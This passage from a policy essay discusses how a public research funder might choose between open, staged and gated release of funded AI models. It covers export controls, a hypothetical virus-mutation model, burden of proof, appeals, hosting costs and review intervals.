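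The government has since used export controls against hosted models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The restriction had ended by early August. A publicly funded host with users in forty countries would face the same problem and would probably have a smaller legal staff to deal with it.

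Gated access can carry more legal risk than open release, although it is meant to be the more cautious choice. American export rules generally don't apply to information that anyone can obtain without restrictions, so a university that posts a model's weights for everyone may not need a licence. It might need one to send the weights only to a single approved scientist in Brazil, depending on what the model contains.

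Export controls may also hinder safety work. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue that regulations meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger. For example, a laboratory might hesitate to let a foreign virologist test its model.

Extending the controls to open weights would be a much bigger step. A second article in Just Security objects that developers would have to check who their users are, which would end open access. It adds that the controls would do little about domestic misuse, and it recommends judging each model separately. A public funder is well placed to do this because it already reviews each project before paying for it.

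### What binds a grant recipient

| Rule | Binding on a grant recipient? | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe's principle | Yes, through the grant agreement | Open data unless the team justifies an exception |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the team puts a general-purpose model on the EU market | Fewer duties for open models below the systemic-risk level |
| US life-science policy | Yes, for federally funded life science | Restricts some experiments, but hardly any models |
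| June order and August framework | No | Voluntary tests of closed models |
| US export controls | Yes, as for anyone under US law | May require a licence for gated or hosted access |
| Bills before Congress | No | None unless they pass |

None of these rules clearly requires a team to test a dangerous specialised model before publishing it. For now, a funder that wants such a test has to write it into the grant.

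Such a condition would still not cover privately funded teams. US screening of synthetic DNA orders has the same gap. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* praises the screening system for federally funded scientists but calls on Congress to cover everyone else. For AI models, the gap would be smaller if only publicly funded laboratories hold the dangerous data.

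### Three projects under three defaults

Suppose one funder supports three AI models that are finished in the same year. The first is a national language model with 20 billion weights, weaker than open models that people can already download. The second predicts protein shapes and was trained on public databases. The third predicts how mutations change a virus's ability to spread and evade immunity, and was trained on data from new experiments that the funder paid for.

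| Project | Open-weights default | Staged default | Gated default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | The team publishes the weights at once | The team compares it with existing open models, then publishes after about two months | The team asks for an exception; the funder agrees and the weights become public |
| Protein model | The team publishes the weights at once | Outside biologists test it on toxins and viral proteins, then the team publishes | Identified scientists get the weights unless the funder grants an exception |
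| Virus model | The team publishes the weights unless the funder shows a reason to stop it | The funder halts the process before any download | A committee admits approved scientists to a hosted version |

For the language model, the defaults differ only in delay and paperwork. Releasing it adds almost no risk, except perhaps from scams in the national language. The main danger of the gated default is that the funder could take six months to answer a simple request while the model becomes outdated.

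The choice of default matters a little more for the protein model. If similar models are already public, a gate would mostly inconvenience scientists. The model would probably count as very low risk under NTI's framework, so a gated default with sensible exceptions would allow its open release. A strict gated default would require every user to have a suitable affiliation, even though another team could rebuild the model from the same databases. If this team had added unpublished measurements of toxins, the funder would need to reassess the model.

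The defaults matter most for the virus model. In the United States, the experiments should go through review long before there is a model to release, because changing a virus in these ways might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. If the independent body allows the work, the plan to reduce its risks can include limits on sharing information. The funder could extend that plan to the model, although the policy does not require this.

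Without such a condition, an open-weights default would let the team publish the model as soon as it was finished. To prevent that, someone at the funder would have to notice the danger, gather evidence and object before publication. A staged default would give the funder more time, but the usual comparison with existing open models would be impossible because none is equivalent. Any useful version of the model would exceed the limit, so the staged release would stop and the model would in practice become gated.

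A careful funder could therefore reach the same results under any of the three defaults, by publishing the first two models and gating the third. The default matters most when the funder is slow or inattentive. Such a funder would accidentally release the virus model if the default were open weights, or restrict the language model if it were gated access. The second mistake is more likely, since harmless models are far more common, but the funder can correct it later.

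### Burden of proof

Whoever has the burden of proof usually loses when the evidence is inconclusive. To prove that the virus model would help an attacker, an objector would have to do something close to the attack. The team, for its part, cannot prove that the model would never help an attacker.

The standard of proof also matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the virus model is dangerous and that, if it is, releasing it would cause an expected fifteen deaths before an equivalent model appeared. A funder that blocks a release only when danger is more likely than not would publish the model. But the expected harm is 0.1 × 15, or 1.5 deaths, which might well outweigh the benefit of giving the model to everyone instead of only to approved scientists. A funder that demanded certainty of safety would make the opposite mistake and withhold nearly everything.

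One solution is to put the burden of proof on anyone who objects to open release, except when a model works in a hazardous field and has no open equivalent. The burden then falls on the team. The funder should also state in the grant what evidence will be enough. For the virus model, that might be a test in which outside specialists retrain it, with pass marks that a committee sets before the team trains the model. This tells the team what it has to show and avoids a dispute over what "safe" means after three years of work.

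### Appeals

A team that loses a release decision should be able to appeal to people who did not make it and get an answer by a fixed deadline. The 90 days in the US life-science policy would be reasonable. The appeal body needs to see the evidence, which is difficult if a security agency supplied it in secret. Members with security clearance could read it and publish a summary. The June executive order offers developers no such protection, since it creates no rights enforceable in court.

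Ordinary appeals help only applicants whom a funder has refused. Someone who thinks a release is too dangerous has no refusal to appeal, and an appeal after publication would be useless. A funder could therefore announce planned releases in hazardous fields a month ahead and let outside scientists object in confidence. To prevent rivals from delaying each other's work, it could require objections to name a specific danger and ignore late ones.

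### Paying for the host

The language and protein models need little money after release, beyond whatever support the funder has promised. The virus model needs a host for as long as it stays gated. Suppose hardware and electricity cost $15,000 a year, and part-time staff who check applicants and monitor use cost $75,000. Five years of gated access would cost $450,000, or 9% of a $5 million grant. These figures are invented, but staff would probably cost more than hardware for any small model with careful checks.

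The funder should set this money aside at the start. If the university has to find it later, the cheapest choices will be to publish the weights or switch the model off, and neither choice would be based on risk. User fees could cover part of the cost, but they would exclude many newcomers like those who benefited when satellite images became cheaper. A shared platform for several models would spread staff costs.

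The money may still run out. In that case the funder could store the weights securely offline, which costs very little, and restart the service if an epidemic made the model valuable. Scientists would lose access in the meantime, but the funder would not have to publish a dangerous model to save money.

### Periodic review

NIH took ten years to reopen most of its genetic summary data, so gated access to a model needs a review date. The interval could be based on biosafety policy. The US life-science policy requires institutions to re-examine the plan for each reviewed project at least once a year. In an August 2026 draft biosafety policy, NIH (2026) proposed approving institutions' compliance statements for four years at a time.

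Four years is too long to wait between reviews of a model, since open models have recently needed only months to catch up with the best closed ones. A yearly review seems more reasonable. It should happen sooner if an open equivalent appears, the weights leak, or someone finds a new way to misuse the model. Reviewers may also need to tighten access, for example if AI agents make a hosted tool much easier for beginners to use.

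The funder also needs a rule for missed reviews. If the gate on a harmless model expires, scientists get the weights and nothing bad happens. But the virus model should stay gated until someone decides, because an overdue review is easier to fix than an accidental release. To keep the delay from becoming permanent, the funder could publish a list of overdue reviews and let any scientist ask the appeal body to take one over.
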